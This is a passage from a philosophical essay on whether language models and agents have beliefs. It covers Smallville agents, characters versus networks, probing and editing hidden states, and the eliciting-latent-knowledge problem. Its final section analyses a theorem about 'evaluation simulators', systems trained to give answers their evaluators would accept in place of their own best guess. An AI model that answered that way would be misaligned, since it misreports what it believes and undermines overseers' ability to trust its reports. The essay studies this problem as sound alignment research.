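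For a dispositionalist who requires only suitable behaviour and reasoning, this is enough for the resident to believe that there will be a party, because it acts in ways that would achieve its goals if there were going to be one. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes good sense as the behaviour of a rational agent with those beliefs. They should agree, because it is hard to see what connects the resident's many conversations unless it believes that there will be a party.

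Language agents meet the conditions of representationalism unusually clearly, though it might seem a more demanding view. A sentence in a resident's file has a meaning, and its presence there helps cause the resident's actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the language of thought for these agents is English. The file is much like Otto's notebook, except that the program consults it automatically.

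Such a file also gives a simple example of a latent belief on the trace account. Suppose a resident's file says that the baker is allergic to nuts, but the program never selects this sentence because it never seems relevant. The sentence is still in the file, where anyone can check it. If the right question would lead the program to select it, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments apply to it too. If nothing would, the sentence is like a trace of "Halloran" that no cue could retrieve, and the two accounts disagree about it in the same way.

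Psychofunctionalists may deny that a system so unlike a human mind has any beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's account, belief is a pattern of dispositions that includes dispositions to feel, so an agent that feels nothing is at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that many theories imply that language agents have beliefs, but the number of theories on each side does not show which theory is true. Their argument from representations also relies on the agents' stored files. If a chatbot has no such files, a representationalist would have to find its beliefs in its parameters or hidden states.

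### Network, character or conversation

All the residents of Smallville used the same trained network, GPT-3.5. One resident could know about the party while another had not heard of it, so these beliefs can't belong to the network. They more plausibly belong to the resident, which consists of the network and a particular file.

A chatbot can also write as many different characters. Asked to play a medieval astronomer, it will write that the Sun goes round the Earth, and in the next conversation it may write as a modern physicist. People who deny that models have beliefs often argue from this that a model only plays whatever character the prompt suggests, just as an actor playing Macbeth says he is king of Scotland without believing it.

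This is a strong objection to applying the elicitation account to the network, since on the existential reading the network would believe whatever any of its characters affirmed. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the character has beliefs. The astronomer may keep his opinions throughout a long conversation, draw conclusions from them and use them to plan an observation. A dispositionalist could reasonably say that the astronomer believes, or at least comes close to believing, that the Sun goes round the Earth.

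The comparison with the actor is also imperfect, because he has opinions of his own, which he keeps after the performance and which explain how he prepares for it. It is an open question whether a network has anything similar. It must contain information about both medieval and modern astronomy to write both characters well, but it could hold that information the way a library holds books by authors who disagree.

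Another candidate for what holds the beliefs is the single conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* compares it with the network by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about the same case in five separate conversations. The researchers then made five copies of each conversation and asked every copy for a probability. With 30 cases in each area, this gave 750 answers per model and area. About half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer.

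The researchers could usually predict a model's decisions better from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped somewhat, presumably because the conversations ran on the same network. The models resemble Owen, whose answers depended on which considerations came to mind.

The conclusion to draw from Sokol and colleagues' experiment depends on whether the believer is the conversation or the network. If it is the conversation, it may have started out believing that the Earth was round and then given up that belief. If it is the network, nothing lasting has changed, and the next conversation will again start with the answer that the Earth is round. A conversation can also have latent beliefs about things nobody has mentioned in it, such as the capital of Spain, but only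 through parameters that it shares with every other conversation.

### Experience and contact with the world

Some philosophers think that only something that can have experiences can have beliefs. If they are right, finding the right believer may not help. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they felt anything. But someone who ties belief to experience can reply that, until we know whether the aliens feel anything, we know only that they behave as if they had beliefs.

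Another objection is that models have no contact with the things their words are about. According to a popular view that goes back to Hilary Putnam, what a thought is about depends partly on its causal connections to the thinker's surroundings. People's thoughts about water concern water because they have drunk it and washed in it, or at least dealt with others who have. A model trained only on text has never encountered water.

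*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) answers that models arguably inherit the meanings of their words from the people who wrote the texts. Most of us can have beliefs about Napoleon's death on St Helena in the same way, without having been there, although we have direct experience of related things, such as other islands. Chalmers adds that some content depends only on what is inside a system. A model's internal states might represent water as the clear liquid found in its surroundings, and for many purposes that content would explain the model's behaviour as well as the inherited meaning does.

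Critics also point out that developers first train models to predict the next word, not to say what is true. Chalmers replies that later training usually rewards true answers, and that predicting words well may require mostly true beliefs about the world. He grants that some answers depend on the prompt, and suggests treating these as cases of in-between belief, where the model might have a belief relative to a context but no stable belief on the matter.

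Chalmers proposes a broader category, which does not require a mind, for researchers who want to avoid these disputes. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. This is a sensible way to study AI systems, but it sets aside whether they believe anything, since few people think a thermostat has beliefs.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

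Chalmers's main proposal is to identify a system's beliefs and goals from its internal workings, without relying on what it says. He suggests that a model's parameters encode its inactive attitudes, while its hidden states encode those active at a given moment. He hopes that researchers will eventually build a "thought logger" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a model playing chess, the log might record its goal of winning and its confidence that a certain move would achieve this.

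No log could list everything a system believes, since it may have endlessly many beliefs, as Cynthia did about her beer. Chalmers considers limiting the log to active judgements, but this would leave out all latent beliefs. His other suggestion, a log that people could search, would suit latent beliefs better.

Philosophers usually decide what an internal state represents by asking what it carries information about and how the system uses it. A 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues tested both. They trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a probe could identify from its hidden states which squares held black pieces. When they altered the hidden states to represent a black piece as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board, so it was using the information.

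In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in two models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, as they reasoned about false claims. A prompt might claim, citing the Encyclopaedia Britannica, that Fiat made a certain Nissan car, and then ask who made it. Other prompts cited an anonymous Reddit post, or told the model to trust either its own knowledge or the user. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false claim.

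The researchers fed each hidden state from the model's reasoning into a separate run of the same model, which had to put it into words. An answer's "dominance" is the share of hidden states that yield a text containing it. If 1,200 of 4,000 hidden states yield "Nissan" and 400 yield "Fiat", their dominance is 0.3 and 0.1, a difference of 0.2. The source of a claim and the instructions both affected this difference, which predicted the final answer. When the researchers strengthened one of the two answers in the hidden states, the model gave that answer between 67 and 85 per cent of the time.

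The last result is good evidence that these hidden states guide what the models say, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. Chalmers stresses that finding a concept is not the same as finding a proposition. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active in a system whether it was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, "Fiat" may turn up often because the model is considering whether the user is wrong. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over all the reasoning, but a model told to treat the user as authoritative might answer "Fiat" without believing it. They also define beliefs as representations that form in response to a prompt, so their method measures occurrent beliefs rather than standing ones.

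Researchers have also tried to implant new standing beliefs by changing a model's parameters. Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues found a middle layer of the model GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they adjusted that layer, the model completed the sentence with "Rome" instead. It also gave people who wanted to see the tower the advice to fly to Rome. The model therefore used the implanted claim as a premise, as representationalists require of a belief.

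Later tests found gaps. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The effect also seemed to depend on particular words rather than the ideas they express. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally use the belief in both directions, though Jack's trouble with apartment 23-H shows that people have such gaps too. The implanted fact seems best described as an in-between belief. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, so facts implanted in newer models may be less fragile.

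### The weather reporter

Even a system with firm beliefs might not report them. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of how to train an AI system to say what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking, unlike in "latent belief". In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues state the problem mathematically and prove that certain kinds of training cannot guarantee a solution.

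In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same reports, so they can check its answers about temperature. Nobody has measured the sunshine. The system may be able to infer it from the other measurements, but the developers can check its answers about sunshine only against their own best guess.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the system's own best guess. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every possible alternative *y*′,

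Pr(*Y* = *y* | *O*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *O*)

where *O* is everything the system observes and Pr is probability according to its own picture of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest when he repeats the linesman's call, but he isn't truthful.

Suppose the developers assume that warm days are sunny and other days are not. This rule holds in all the training reports, which come from a single summer, but the system has learned a better way to infer sunshine.

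| Report | System's probability of sunshine | Honest answer | Answer the developers would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry, during training | 0.95 | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cool and wet, during training | 0.05 | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Cold and dry, after training | 0.90 | Sunny | Not sunny |

A system that always gives the honest answer gets full marks in training, and so does one that always gives the answer the developers would accept. Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator. The two systems give different answers only on the cold, dry day, when it is too late to use feedback to tell them apart.

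The main theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform perfectly in training, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A further theorem covers evaluators that do make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every fully capable system will be an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would sometimes lose marks.

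According to a more encouraging theorem, a capable enough system with enough information always guesses correctly in suitable environments, so its honest answers are also true. If developers could check every answer, they could then reward honesty by rewarding truth. But people often cannot check the answers to the questions they most want to ask.

The proofs assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand the questions in the same way, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. They also cover only questions about the value of a variable. The problem would probably be harder with a system that has very different concepts, since it might have no belief that corresponds to the question.

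The main theorem's most important assumption is that the training method does not favor any one of several equally successful systems. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption. But real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, even when both would score equally well. If learning to report one's own best guess is simpler than learning to predict an evaluator's, training may usually produce honest systems. The theorem rules out certainty about which kind of system training will produce, but it does not give the probability of either.

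The problem makes sense only if belief is something more than what a system would affirm. On the plain elicitation account, a system that answered "not sunny" to every question about the cold, dry day would believe the day was not sunny, and there would be nothing hidden to elicit. A broader dispositionalist could look at the system's other behavior. If it controlled solar panels and turned them to catch the sun, that would be evidence that it expected sunshine.

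The theorem also does not rule out training that uses a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. For example, developers could reward answers that match what a probe finds in the hidden states. But they would have to train the probe on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, what the system believes and what the developers would accept may be the same, so the probe could learn to detect either one.
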